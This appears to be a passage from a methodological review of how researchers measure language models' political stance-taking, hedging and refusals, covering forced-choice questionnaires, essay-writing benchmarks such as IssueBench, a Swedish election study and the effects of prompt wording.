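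In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2025) compared a word search with a judgment of meaning. They asked seven models 23 yes-or-no questions about human rights for each of 205 national and ethnic groups, such as whether members of the group should have the right to seek asylum. GPT-4.1 Mini gave at least one answer without the word "yes" for 82.5 percent of the groups. The figure fell to 11.1 percent when LLM judges assessed whether the answers meant yes, so most of the apparent reluctance came from the model's choice of words.

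Javed and colleagues measured hedging separately and defined it as any reference to an opposing view, even a brief one, so an answer could affirm a right and still hedge. They didn't count answers that mentioned an opposing view only to refute it, or that described the legal situation in a country. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always included a "yes", but it hedged at least once for 28.6 percent of the groups, more than any other model. That percentage counts every group for which the model hedged on at least one of 23 questions, so the rate per answer is much lower.

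On average, the models hedged most on the right to take part in elections, and none hedged on slavery or torture. Adding "Given their history" to the question made every model hedge more. The researchers regard all this hedging as a fault because they take the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to express a consensus.

Judges can also read a politely worded preference as no preference. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave models personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the models replied with free-form advice, GPT-4.1-mini sorted the replies by whom they blamed. In a check on 59 replies, it found no verdict in 40 percent, while human raters found none in 15 to 19 percent. The researchers suspect that it treated hedged advice as a refusal to judge. The same mistake in a political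 test would lower the measured rate at which a model takes a stance.

### Hedging on moral and political topics

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also counted words in four models' explanations of their verdicts on 2,939 of these conflicts. They subtracted the number of uncertainty words, such as "seems" and "perhaps", from the number of confidence words, such as "clearly" and "certainly", and divided by the length of the text. Retelling a conflict in the third person moved this score towards confidence by 0.082 words per 100, or about one word in every 1,200. Adding that other people blamed the narrator moved it about half as far towards uncertainty. Some trivial edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, moved it by up to 0.025. Differences this small show up only across thousands of answers, so a reader of one short explanation would be unlikely to notice them.

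Graded scores have shown larger differences between models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) rated how much models hedged and discussed tradeoffs during conversations meant to persuade people about politics. With a plain prompt, GPT averaged 3.10, Grok 2.33, Claude 2.25 and Gemini 1.91. A second prompt, labelled "info", left the order unchanged but raised every score by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points, more than the gap between Grok and Claude.

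Models don't necessarily hedge more than people do. In the 2025 persuasion study with the unreliable booster list, people and models tried to influence someone taking a quiz, and the people used hedging words about 40 percent more often than the models did. But the models' task was to persuade, so the result doesn't apply to an assistant asked for its opinion on abortion.

### How Americans rated the answers

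Word counts and LLM judges don't measure how readers perceive an answer. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked Americans to rate the slant of the answers. The topics included the death penalty, school vouchers and birthright citizenship (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). The Washington Post later reused the researchers' questions in its own test.

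In the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them. They made 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 each. On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats still perceived one in the models of seven of the eight companies. Respondents saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's.

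The researchers then instructed models to take a neutral stance. On the death penalty, a Google model given this instruction acknowledged uncertainty and gave strong arguments for both abolishing and keeping it. An Alibaba model without the instruction had argued for abolition and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. The neutral answers were more likely to contain words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides". Respondents found these answers less slanted and of higher quality, and said they trusted them more. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, who also reported modestly more interest in using the models.

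Hall, in *AI's Political Architecture*, describes a later round with models released by late summer 2025. Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers that readers had scored as unslanted. Each party's supporters rated answers slanted their own way more highly than the other party's supporters did, but still preferred the unslanted ones. These survey ratings are evidence against the idea that people mainly want an assistant to agree with them, though someone who uses an assistant every day might choose differently.

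### Balance and the vocabulary of balance

The neutrality instruction changed both the wording and the content of the answers. The Google model's answer contained arguments from both sides, which is a good reason to call it balanced regardless of its wording. But readers may also have responded to the vocabulary. This invented answer uses two of the words that marked the neutral answers but gives only one side: "The death penalty is a complex issue that deserves careful consideration. Because an execution can never be undone, states should abolish it."

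A researcher could separate the two effects by showing readers this answer with and without its first sentence, and doing the same with an answer that argues both sides. If the added sentence made the one-sided answer seem more neutral, readers would be responding to the wording itself. Comparing models with and without the neutrality instruction can't separate the effects, because both the wording and the arguments changed.

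The hedge lists would be little help here because both lists used in the table above omit "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides", so the counts could miss the words that set the neutral answers apart. Anthropic's opposing-perspectives score comes closer to measuring this difference, since its judge checks for any acknowledgement of the other side. In the persuasion study, GPT hedged the most and Gemini the least, yet Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's respondents saw the most slant in OpenAI's models and the least in Google's. The two studies used different tasks and probably different model versions, but researchers still can't assume that a model that hedges more will seem more neutral.

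Ratings of slant can't replace the stance-taking rate either. The researchers average the ratings, and a neutral average, such as an overall mean of 5 on Timoneda's scale, doesn't show how often a model took a position. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) criticises the study for measuring only liberal or conservative slant, when a question may divide people in other ways, and for not rigorously defining terms such as "balance" and "neutral".

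The ratings do measure well how answers look to American readers, and LLM judges are a poor substitute for those readers. Hall reports that models' own ratings of political bias often differ from the public's. He also accepts that an accurate answer may seem slanted and that a neutral one may be wrong. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini answered that both were bad and that each person had to decide, and Google soon corrected the answer.

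## Questionnaires and forced-choice questions

The oldest way to test a model's politics is to give it a questionnaire written for people. The researcher shows the model a statement such as "The country should close its nuclear power stations", lists options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and records which one it picks. The statements may come from opinion surveys, quizzes that match voters with parties, or the Political Compass test, an online quiz that places people on left–right and libertarian–authoritarian axes.

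Questionnaires and forced-choice questions measure the stance-taking rate poorly because their format largely determines it. A forced-choice prompt includes an instruction to pick one of the listed options. Unless those options include an opt-out, such as "neutral" or "refused", the model can avoid taking a side only by disregarding the instruction.

### How the instruction affects refusals

Several early studies gave models quizzes of this kind and placed them broadly left of centre. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues criticised the method in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* According to *MillStone*, they found that a model's answers depended heavily on whether it had to choose an option or could respond freely, and that small rewordings with the same meaning could also change them. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, using voting-advice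 questionnaires from seven EU countries. They proposed tests of whether a model's leaning stays the same when the prompt changes and whether it is consistent across policies. They set a higher standard for saying that a model has a political worldview than for saying that it has a political bias.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how the instruction affects refusals. The study gave six models 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions, with "Refused" among the options. A response counted as a refusal if the model picked that option or declined in its own words. Llama2-7b-Chat, a small model from Meta, refused 51.4 percent of the time, while the largest version refused less than 10 percent of the time.

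The researchers tried four instructions with the same questions. The mildest was to select one of the listed options, and stricter ones were to give only a single letter or to start with one. Stricter instructions generally produced fewer refusals, and every model except Llama2-7b-Chat refused most often under the mildest. A model's refusal rate on these questions therefore depended partly on how the formatting instruction was worded.

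The fourth instruction included a sample question with the answer "C". With this instruction, C was the largest Llama2 model's most likely first letter about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when the researchers asked it to start with a letter. They shuffled the options between runs, so C didn't stand for any particular opinion and the model was largely copying the example.

Many studies of that period recorded only this most likely first letter. Before a model writes anything, it assigns a probability to each possible way of beginning, so researchers can compare the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" without reading a reply. This produces a choice even if the model would have declined to answer. The study that introduced OpinionQA also left "Refused" out of the comparison, so it always recorded one of the other options. For Llama2-7b-Chat, Wang and colleagues found that the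 most likely letter differed from the written answer on up to 66.2 percent of questions. Refusals explained much of this difference, but the two methods also disagreed when the model did answer.

### When the prompt allows only two answers

*MillStone* uses a stricter format with no opt-out. It covers 107 issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, ranging from gun control to whether golf is a sport. Each prompt describes two positions neutrally and asks the model to choose A or B, with an instruction such as "No neutral responses allowed". The researchers wrote three pairs of prompt templates, and the two templates in each pair differ only in which position comes first. They ran each of the six templates 15 times, so each model gave 90 answers per issue.

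Claude Opus 4 refused 83.3 percent of the time on gun control, 76.7 percent on American socialism and 74.4 percent on reparations for slavery. It refused more than 30 percent of the time on 19 of the 107 issues. The other models refused 0.2 percent of the time on average. A program searched each response for an A or a B and labelled everything else "other", so some of these refusals may have been answers in a format the program couldn't read.

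The comparison is less complete than it appears from the averages. The researchers tested the OpenAI and xAI models on only ten issues, after excluding issues on which Claude Opus 4 refused more often than it chose either side. On gun control, they could compare Claude Opus 4 only with Google and Meta models and a smaller Claude model.

Claude Opus 4's refusals disappeared when the researchers added arguments to the prompt, even when they included equally many for each side. If the model learned in training to refuse questions about its political views, as the researchers suspect, the arguments may have made the request look more like a task of weighing documents than a question about its views. The same model can take a stance on the same issue less than 20 percent of the time or close to 100 percent of the time, depending on what else is in the prompt.

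A model has to break an explicit rule to refuse a forced-choice question, so a refusal is stronger evidence here than in reply to an open question. Picking a side is weaker evidence, because the model may only be following the rule. The share of answers that pick a side is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how often the model would take one if it were free to decline.

Newer models also nearly always comply when told to choose an answer. In *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues gave six models 160 prompts on ten topics, ending with the instruction "Answer Yes or No, and briefly explain your reasoning." They counted a response as balanced if it avoided both answers, whether by refusing, hedging or discussing the question. The share of balanced responses ranged from 0 to 11 percent, depending on the topic, model and settings, and was usually zero. Balanced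 responses were most common on abortion and LGBT rights. Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and the Swiss model Apertus never gave one. Gemini 3 Pro gave the most, at 7.6 percent when the user stated a belief and then simply asked the question. Every prompt began with the user's belief, so these rates don't show how the models would respond to a user who hadn't revealed one.

A yes-or-no format can also hide a moderate position. Adas and colleagues asked whether abortion is "totally justified" and whether it is "totally unjustified". Someone who thinks it is justified in some cases would consistently answer no to both. Timoneda's scheme would record this position as a compromise, but here it counts as agreeing with the user in one case and disagreeing in the other. The abortion results fit this pattern, since the models agreed with the user about half the time whichever belief the user stated. However,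 models that disagreed with each other could have produced the same average, so the results are consistent with either explanation.

### When the list includes an opt-out

Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, let models answer any question with "Neutral" or "Refused" instead of taking a side. They asked ten models questions on 20 topics, including free speech, surrogacy and lifestyle, and repeated each question five times. They group neutral choices and refusals together as impartial answers, although Chalkidis warns that even a neutral score alone can mean even-handedness, ambivalence or a failure to commit.

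Their non-neutrality index gives an impartial answer 0, a mild opinion 0.5 and a strong one 1, and averages the results. It isn't a stance-taking rate, because a model that always mildly agrees and a model that strongly agrees half the time and is otherwise neutral both score 0.5. It does set limits on the rate, however. If *a* is the share of mild opinions and *b* the share of strong ones, then

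index = 0.5a + b, and S = a + b

so S can't be lower than the index or higher than twice the index. When the researchers asked for a direct answer, Qwen 2.5 scored 0.36, which means it took a position between 36 and 72 percent of the time. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.79, so it took a position at least 79 percent of the time. Qwen must have given an impartial answer at least 28 percent of the time, far more often than most models refused in *MillStone*.

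That difference suggests that an opt-out makes declining much more common, but the two studies used different questions and mostly different models. Measuring the opt-out's effect requires comparing answers to the same questions with and without it, which neither study did.

In other cases, models rarely use the neutral option. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) uses 19 policy debates that divide people within the same political camp. They include nuclear power, which Germany has given up and France still uses, and sex work, which is legal and regulated in New Zealand, while Sweden punishes the buyer. Each answer is normal policy somewhere, so there is little reason for a model to treat either as unacceptable.

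In Nikolaev's study, the model places itself on a five-point scale between two positions. It can avoid both only by choosing the midpoint, which stands for indifference. The models seldom chose it, and frontier models hedged no more often than smaller ones. The models often contradicted themselves, but they agreed with each other remarkably closely on the issues where they did take a stance.

The models may have avoided the midpoint partly because it implies having no preference. A model that has learned to say both sides have good arguments isn't necessarily indifferent between them, and the scale has no option for that position or for declining to answer. Kour and colleagues' "Refused" option at least lets a model decline without claiming to have no preference.

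### When the order of the options decides the answer

Nikolaev presented the positions in both orders and found a bias towards whichever came last. The table shows how such a bias affects the results for three invented models that have to choose between keeping and closing nuclear power stations.

| Model | "Close" listed last | "Keep" listed last | What the choices show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled preference | Keep | Keep | A stance that survives the change |
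| Pull towards the last option | Close | Keep | An effect of the order |
| Random choice | Either | Either | Nothing, even if the choices match |

A researcher who presented the answer options in only one order would record a stance-taking rate of 100 percent for all three models. Averaging the answers from both orders cancels the pull towards the last option and so corrects the measured direction of lean, but it makes the second model look like a centrist. To find out whether the model has a stance, the researcher has to check whether its two choices on each question match.

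Even matching choices can overstate the number of settled preferences. Suppose a model has a settled answer to a share *c* of the questions. If it always picks the last option on the rest, its choices match on exactly *c* of the questions. If it picks at random on the rest, half of those will match by luck:

match rate = c + (1 − c)/2, so c = 2 × match rate − 1

A match rate of 80 percent would then mean that the model had settled answers to only 60 percent of the questions.

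*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) presented the options in both orders in scenarios where two values conflict, and kept only the choices that stayed the same. On a scenario about chemotherapy, 99.1 percent of the frontier models' consistent choices favoured honesty. Reversing the options changed the choice only 2.7 percent of the time, the lowest rate for any scenario. This may be because order mainly decides the answer when a model has no strong preference. If so, order effects are likely to be worst on closely balanced questions, which are the most important to measure in a study of contested questions.

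Rewording a question can have the same effect as reordering it. On 6 of the 12 issues that divided the models most in *MillStone*, Llama 3.1 8B chose the position in favour in exactly 83.3 percent of its answers. It would get that share, five sixths, if it favoured the position every time under five of the wordings and opposed it every time under the sixth. A prompt with its two sides mislabelled could produce the same figure, but that is less likely because another model scored exactly 0 percent on four of those issues. The average may therefore reflect one wording that completely reverses the model's preference, rather than a strong preference that occasionally wavers.

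A majority vote across wordings can hide such reversals. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* asked nine models which side is justified in the Kashmir dispute between India and Pakistan. It recorded each model's most common answer across the three versions of the question, which was India for eight of the nine. Seven of those eight sided with Pakistan in at least one version. The results table marks these cases with an asterisk, but a reader who looks only at the labels would see near-unanimous support for India.

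Models may also favour "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, and researchers have looked for the same tendency in models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites work by Tjuatja and colleagues, who tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions and found that they generally didn't show people's response biases. It also cites a study by Braun in which models leaned towards "no" in English. In the paper's own results, some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". Researchers therefore can't apply one correction to every model, but they can also ask about the opposite statement and count a stance only if the model agrees with one and rejects the other. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) addresses the same problem by adding free-text answers, which don't require the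 model to agree or disagree.

### Model size, newer versions and reasoning

A score near the centre is weak evidence that a small model is neutral, because a model that agrees with left-wing and right-wing statements almost at random will also average near the centre. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) measured how consistently models' choices pointed in a political direction, with 0.5 as the level expected by chance. On economic questions, the figure rose with model size from 0.50 to 0.71 among Google's Gemma 3 models and from 0.55 to 0.67 among Alibaba's Qwen 3 models.

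Model size doesn't have a consistent effect on how often models decline. Wang and colleagues found that larger Llama2 models refused less often, while Nikolaev found that both large and small models rarely chose the midpoint. Training may matter more than size. Wang and colleagues also compared two versions of a Mistral model of the same size. The newer one refused more often, which they attribute to stronger safety training.

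Kour and colleagues found a change in the opposite direction, with newer versions less neutral than older ones. Their clearest case is IBM's Granite, whose index rose from 0.47 to 0.69 between two versions of the same size. DeepSeek's rose from 0.51 to 0.65. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o differed by only 0.02 when they answered directly. The largest increase, from 0.43 to 0.79, was between two Llama models, but the newer one also had more than 20 times as many parameters, so the researchers can't separate the effect of version from that of size. All of these models are old now, and the trend may not have continued.

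Kour and colleagues also tested whether models become more neutral if they reason before answering. They compared direct answers with answers that followed written reasoning, then asked each model to review its reasoning and answer again. Reasoning raised the index for six models and lowered it for four. GPT-4o went from 0.45 to 0.64 and Qwen 2.5 from 0.36 to 0.54, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.79 to 0.69. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 0.43 to 0.25. Reviewing the reasoning usually made a model more neutral, but never changed the index by more than 0.03.

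In these results, reasoning changes how often some models take a position, but it doesn't make models neutral in general. Adas and colleagues compared medium and high settings for the built-in reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano. The setting made almost no difference to how often the models followed the user's instructions or agreed with the user's belief. Adas and colleagues did not test these models with reasoning switched off, so their result concerns only the amount of reasoning.

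### Does a forced choice reveal a preference or create one?

Some researchers use forced-choice questions to uncover preferences that a model does not otherwise express. If a model has been trained to answer political questions with a balanced summary, an open question will mostly measure that habit. A forced choice rules out the summary, so the answer may show what the model would favour when it has to recommend a policy or rank two candidates.

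The best evidence for this view is that on 21 issues in *MillStone*, the models tested on the full set almost all chose the same side, across every wording and both orders. Random answers or a bias towards one place in the list couldn't produce that. Many of the 21 issues, such as climate change, police body cameras and whether golf is a sport, are weak examples of hidden opinions. But the models were also nearly unanimous in supporting medical aid in dying and voting rights for people with felony convictions, both contested in the United States.

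Critics reply that a stable choice may still be a product of the format. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that a forced-choice test can't distinguish a model with a liberal bias from one whose default choices happen to match liberal positions on the questions asked. In its experiment, a model responded to all 84 prompts with neutral text that covered several perspectives. A probe, which is a classifier that estimates partisanship from a model's internal activity, placed nearly all the responses slightly on the Republican side, whereas forced-choice studies of other models have usually found a lean to the left.

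This result shows that a model can write balanced text while its internal activity still carries partisan information, as those who look for hidden preferences would expect. But the probe pointed in the opposite direction from the usual forced-choice result, so it doesn't support the idea that a forced choice simply reveals the model's internal preferences. The comparison is loose because the forced-choice results come from other studies and models. A better test would apply the probe, open questions and forced choices to one model on the same issues.

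Instructions can also produce a choice directly. Adas and colleagues told models to focus on evidence that either supported or challenged the user's view, while keeping the question and the user's stated belief the same. On abortion, the models' answers followed the instruction 78.5 percent of the time. A researcher who used only one of the two instructions could easily have recorded the resulting "yes" or "no" as the model's opinion.

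The dispute therefore has different answers for different questions. It is reasonable to call a model's choice a preference if the model takes the same position when the options are reversed, when the question is worded in several ways, and when it is given the opposite statement. The model's support for medical aid in dying passed the first two of these checks. The Kashmir answers changed with the wording, so it would be a mistake to call them a stance. Studies that report only the share of questions on which a model picked a side mix the two kinds of result.

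Even a stable preference may not affect what the model does elsewhere. Kour and colleagues caution that a model that states a pro-life position in a questionnaire won't necessarily apply it when advising a user. They also asked the models directly which side of each topic they identified with. The models often described themselves as less progressive than their answers to the longer questionnaire implied, so even two questionnaires can give different results for the same model's preferences.

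## Essays and other texts on neutrally worded issues

A model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict how it handles the tasks people give it, and writing is one of the most common of these. Someone who asks for a blog post about AI regulation may get one that argues for or against regulation, and may publish the post under their own name. Researchers therefore began asking models to write texts and recording which side, if any, each text takes.

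Writing tools can also influence their users. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* cites work by Jakesch, Williams-Ceci and colleagues on how biased suggestions shape users' attitudes, sometimes without the users noticing. Chalkidis gives another reason for the change of method. A multiple-choice question looks like a test, and a model that detects a test may answer differently than it would to a user.

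### From real requests to test prompts

Röttger and colleagues built IssueBench from five collections of real conversations between people and language models. It has about 2.5 million prompts, compared with 26,000 in the next largest open-ended test they list. They started with 1.77 million opening messages and dropped those that weren't in English or were clearly unrelated to politics or writing, such as those about programming. From the remaining 408,000, GPT-4 picked out about 32,100 related to politics. These messages supplied both the issues and the writing tasks.

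The researchers used software to group messages with similar meanings into 396 clusters. They discarded clusters of spam, very toxic messages, questions about future events and requests that shared only a format, then took one issue from each of the remaining 212. Most of the issues are contested, such as cryptocurrency regulation, but 25 concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as murder and fascism. Each issue has three wordings. The neutral wording only names the issue ("capitalism"), while the other two describe it as good or bad, so the model is asked to write for one side.

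GPT-4 also labelled about 8,700 of the political messages, roughly a quarter, as requests for writing help. Four graduate students replaced the issue in each request with a blank and removed any words that favoured a side. They kept everything else, including spelling mistakes, so a request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about", followed by the blank. This produced 3,916 different templates for essays, stories, scripts and many other kinds of text.

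Combining 212 issues, three wordings of each issue and 3,916 templates gives 2,490,576 prompts. The experiments used 1,000 of the templates and collected five texts per prompt, so each model wrote, for example, 5,000 texts about capitalism without being told to take a side. An LLM judge graded each text on the five-point stance scale. With this many texts per issue, chance has little effect on the share of texts given each grade, and the main sources of error are the wording of the issues and the judge.

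### Default stances can be neutral

A model has a default stance on an issue if at least half of its texts get the same label when the prompt names no side. Röttger and colleagues tested eight models in November 2024, and each had a default stance on at least 70 percent of the issues. In the journal version, they report on ten models and again describe such tendencies as common and persistent.

Neutral text also counts as a default, and it was the most common default for every model. The table lists neutral and one-sided defaults separately, as percentages of the 212 issues.

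| Model | One-sided default | Neutral default | No default |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52 | 33 | 15 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 50 | 31 | 19 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 50 | 31 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 26 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46 | 29 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 45 | 36 | 19 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 43 | 33 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 32 | 25 |

The models had one-sided defaults on roughly half of the issues. Refusal was the default only for Llama 3.1 8B, on one issue. Favourable texts usually included some hedging. For example, GPT-4o-mini's default was mostly favourable on 55 issues and entirely favourable on 12.

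Most people would want some of these one-sided defaults, since few users would expect a balanced essay on domestic violence. But the 25 issues about crime and hateful ideology can't account for most of these defaults. Even if GPT-4o-mini had a one-sided default on all 25, it would still have one on 86 of the other 187 issues, or 46 percent.

The next table lists the issues on which a single label was most dominant in GPT-4o-mini's texts.

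| Dominant label | Issues |
|---|---|
| Neutral or ambivalent | The ethics of abortion, the ethics of genetic engineering, the impact of social media on society, the societal impact of AI, US Democrats and Republicans |
| Only favourable | The use of gender-inclusive language, the reduction of carbon emissions, gender diversity, environmental sustainability, helping the homeless |
| Only unfavourable | Domestic violence, the Holocaust, racial discrimination, sexual coercion, racism |

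GPT-4o-mini rarely took a side on the ethics of abortion but consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language, which also divides Americans. The wording may explain part of this difference. "The ethics of abortion" refers to a debate, but a writer given a goal such as "the reduction of carbon emissions" could reasonably respond by explaining how to reach it.

Wording isn't the whole explanation, though. "The ethics of the death penalty" also names a debate, but the models' share of unfavourable texts on it was about 50 percentage points higher than their share of favourable ones. Democratic voters were almost evenly split on the same issue, although the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues with matching voter data.

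The eight models had very similar patterns of stances. The two largest differences both concerned China. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B often wrote neutral texts about internet restrictions there, while the other models clearly leaned against them. Qwen also wrote mostly favourable texts about China's political system.

### Six newer models before the Swedish election

Newer models differ much more in how often their texts take a side. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* applied the IssueBench design to Swedish politics before the election of 13 September 2026. The researchers took 97 propositions from three online voter guides, added ten of their own, and combined them with 77 IssueBench templates translated into Swedish. They sent each prompt once to each of six models in July and August 2026. Of 148,302 requests, 146,350 produced a usable text. Most of the others were blank responses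 from DeepSeek that had hit a length limit, and the researchers treat these as missing data.

The models refused 0.9 percent of requests. DeepSeek refused most often, at 2.9 percent, followed by Claude (0.9), Grok (0.7), Gemini (0.6), GPT (0.2) and Mistral (0.1). These rates include requests that named a side, but even if every refusal had been a response to a neutral prompt, the refusal rate on neutral prompts would have been below 3 percent. In this setting, refusal rates are a poor measure of how willing a model is to take a stance, and most of the variation is in the texts themselves.

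The table shows the percentage of the 107 propositions on which at least half of a model's texts got the same label. When that label was one-sided, it was always favourable.

| Model | One-sided majority | Neutral majority | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 47 | 8 | 45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36 | 10 | 54 |
| Mistral Large | 29 | 21 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 40 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 29 | 51 |
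| GPT | 7 | 72 | 21 |

These are shares of propositions, so they only set limits on the stance-taking rate. GPT had neutral majorities on 72 percent of the propositions, so at least 36 percent of all its texts were neutral and its stance-taking rate can't exceed 64 percent. Grok's one-sided majorities mean its rate was at least 23 percent. The two ranges overlap, so the table doesn't prove that Grok took a side more often, although that is by far the most likely reading.

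A model can write many one-sided texts on an issue even when no single label covers most of its responses. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 12 texts in favour, 37 against and 25 that were neutral, and it refused three times. No label reached half, but 64 percent of the responses took a side. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, 55 of Grok's 77 responses were in favour, 5 were against and 14 were neutral. The other five models' responses to that proposition were almost exactly neutral on average.

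The neutral prompts in this study are a problem because a Swedish proposition states what should happen, whereas IssueBench's neutral wording only names an issue. The researchers' own example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. A writer given that assignment would argue for the euro whatever they thought of it, so many of the favourable texts may show only that the model did the task.

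The results fit this explanation. No model had an unfavourable majority on any of the 107 propositions, which the researchers say may be partly due to how the propositions were worded and chosen. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. The parties on the nationalist and Christian right support the repeal, and the two positions usually belong to opposite camps. Grok opposed the first and strongly supported the second.

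Texts are stronger evidence of a model's default when they go against the prompt's wording, as Grok's texts against a third legal gender and GPT's neutral majorities do. Grok's 50 favourable majorities are weaker evidence because the prompts pushed towards favourable texts.

The figures are also provisional. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and have not finished checking its labels against human coders. Each model wrote only 77 texts per proposition under the neutral wording, so a different selection of templates could move a proposition across the 50 percent line. The templates range from "Explain X" to "Write a manifesto about X", and a writer would normally take a side in a manifesto. The researchers have not yet compared the different types of text.

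The study also compares the models with Sweden's parties. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### How much the prompt changes the result

Chalkidis's comparison of templates with complete, machine-written prompts shows how much the choice of prompt can change the result. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the complete prompts from detailed instructions, with real user messages as examples. Each set had 450 prompts per topic, split equally among requests for writing, information and opinions, and also among users who were neutral, favoured one side or favoured the other. Three LLM judges graded the answers by majority vote, and Chalkidis averaged the grades on a scale from −2 to +2, with 0 as neutral.

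For neutral users, GPT-5.4 mini's average lean was 0.48 points from neutral with templates and 0.07 with complete prompts. The table gives the distance from neutral for the writing requests alone.

| Topic | Templates | Complete prompts | Side favoured with templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.56 | 0.06 | Urgent action |
| Russia and Ukraine | 1.36 | 0.02 | Ukraine |
| Immigration | 0.46 | 0.00 | More open immigration |
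| Israel and Palestine | 0.32 | 0.00 | Palestinians |
| US and Israel against Iran | 0.02 | 0.00 | Almost none |

On the sixth topic, the adoption of AI, the two methods differed by at most 0.08 points. Grok 4.3 showed a similar overall pattern.

These averages measure lean, but a large average also implies a minimum rate of stance-taking. No text can score more than 2 points from neutral, so an average of 1.56 means that at least 78 percent of the texts on climate change, excluding refusals, took a side. A small average implies almost no minimum. The complete prompts probably produced more balanced texts, but the averages alone aren't enough to show it.

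Chalkidis attributes the gap to the inserted phrases. The neutral phrase for climate change was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which suggests that a response is needed. The one for Ukraine included "the Russian invasion", which many readers would take as a criticism of Russia. He had already chosen the least suggestive phrases he could find, and a version that mentioned the severity of climate change drew even more one-sided answers. Climate change and Ukraine accounted for 85 percent of the total difference between the methods on neutral prompts. The results were much closer on topics with less suggestive phrases.

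Some of IssueBench's one-sided defaults may have the same cause. "The reduction of carbon emissions" is a likely example, though an issue such as "capitalism" gives the model much less of a hint. Chalkidis's figures can't be used to correct the results for IssueBench's 212 issues, because he wrote his own phrases for six topics.

The complete prompts could also bias the results, in their case towards balance. Chalkidis instructed Claude to make the neutral prompts sound even-handed, and a user who sounds even-handed may get a more balanced text than one who just names a topic. Responses to real requests would show which method comes closer to ordinary use, but the chat logs contained only six neutral writing requests about immigration and nine about Israel and Palestine, too few for a reliable estimate. For now, it is safest to treat the gap between the two methods as a measure of how uncertain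 the results are on topics that are hard to name neutrally.

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) used 36,000 writing prompts in English and Chinese on 60 issues taken from American and Chinese news. Both the prompt's language and the country where a model was developed affected the stance of the texts. Language mattered more on China-related issues, particularly sovereignty and human rights, while the model's origin was the better predictor on American governance and foreign policy.

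Differences between Western languages may be smaller. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) gave models questionnaires in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian and found few significant differences. One exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. The study didn't include Swedish, and questionnaire answers may not predict how a model writes.

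### Is the text the model's own view?

Such tests measure what users receive when they ask for a common type of help, and they use far more prompts than a questionnaire does. If a model's essays on a topic usually favour one side, users will see that side more often, whatever the reason.

The reason a model takes a stance matters if a researcher wants to call that stance an opinion. An essay in favour of same-sex marriage might reflect a partisan lean, but Röttger and colleagues point out that it might also come from training the model to encourage fairness and kindness. Their data can't distinguish these explanations. The model may also be writing what it predicts the user wants, as a speechwriter does.

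Some evidence suggests that models' writing leans the same way as their stated opinions. Weeber and colleagues had models write summaries on four policy areas and found mostly the same left-leaning tendency as in the questionnaires. But the check was small, and they asked for opinionated summaries, which gave the models a reason to take a side.

How often a model takes a side can differ greatly between writing texts and answering direct questions. OpenAI's model wrote mostly neutral texts on 72 percent of the Swedish propositions, but GPT-5.5 took a position in about 93 percent of its answers when Timoneda asked directly about abortion. The questions differed, and the model versions may have too, so the size of the gap means little. Still, a researcher who had seen only the Swedish texts would probably have expected GPT-5.5 to stay neutral.

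## Requests to write one-sided or critical texts

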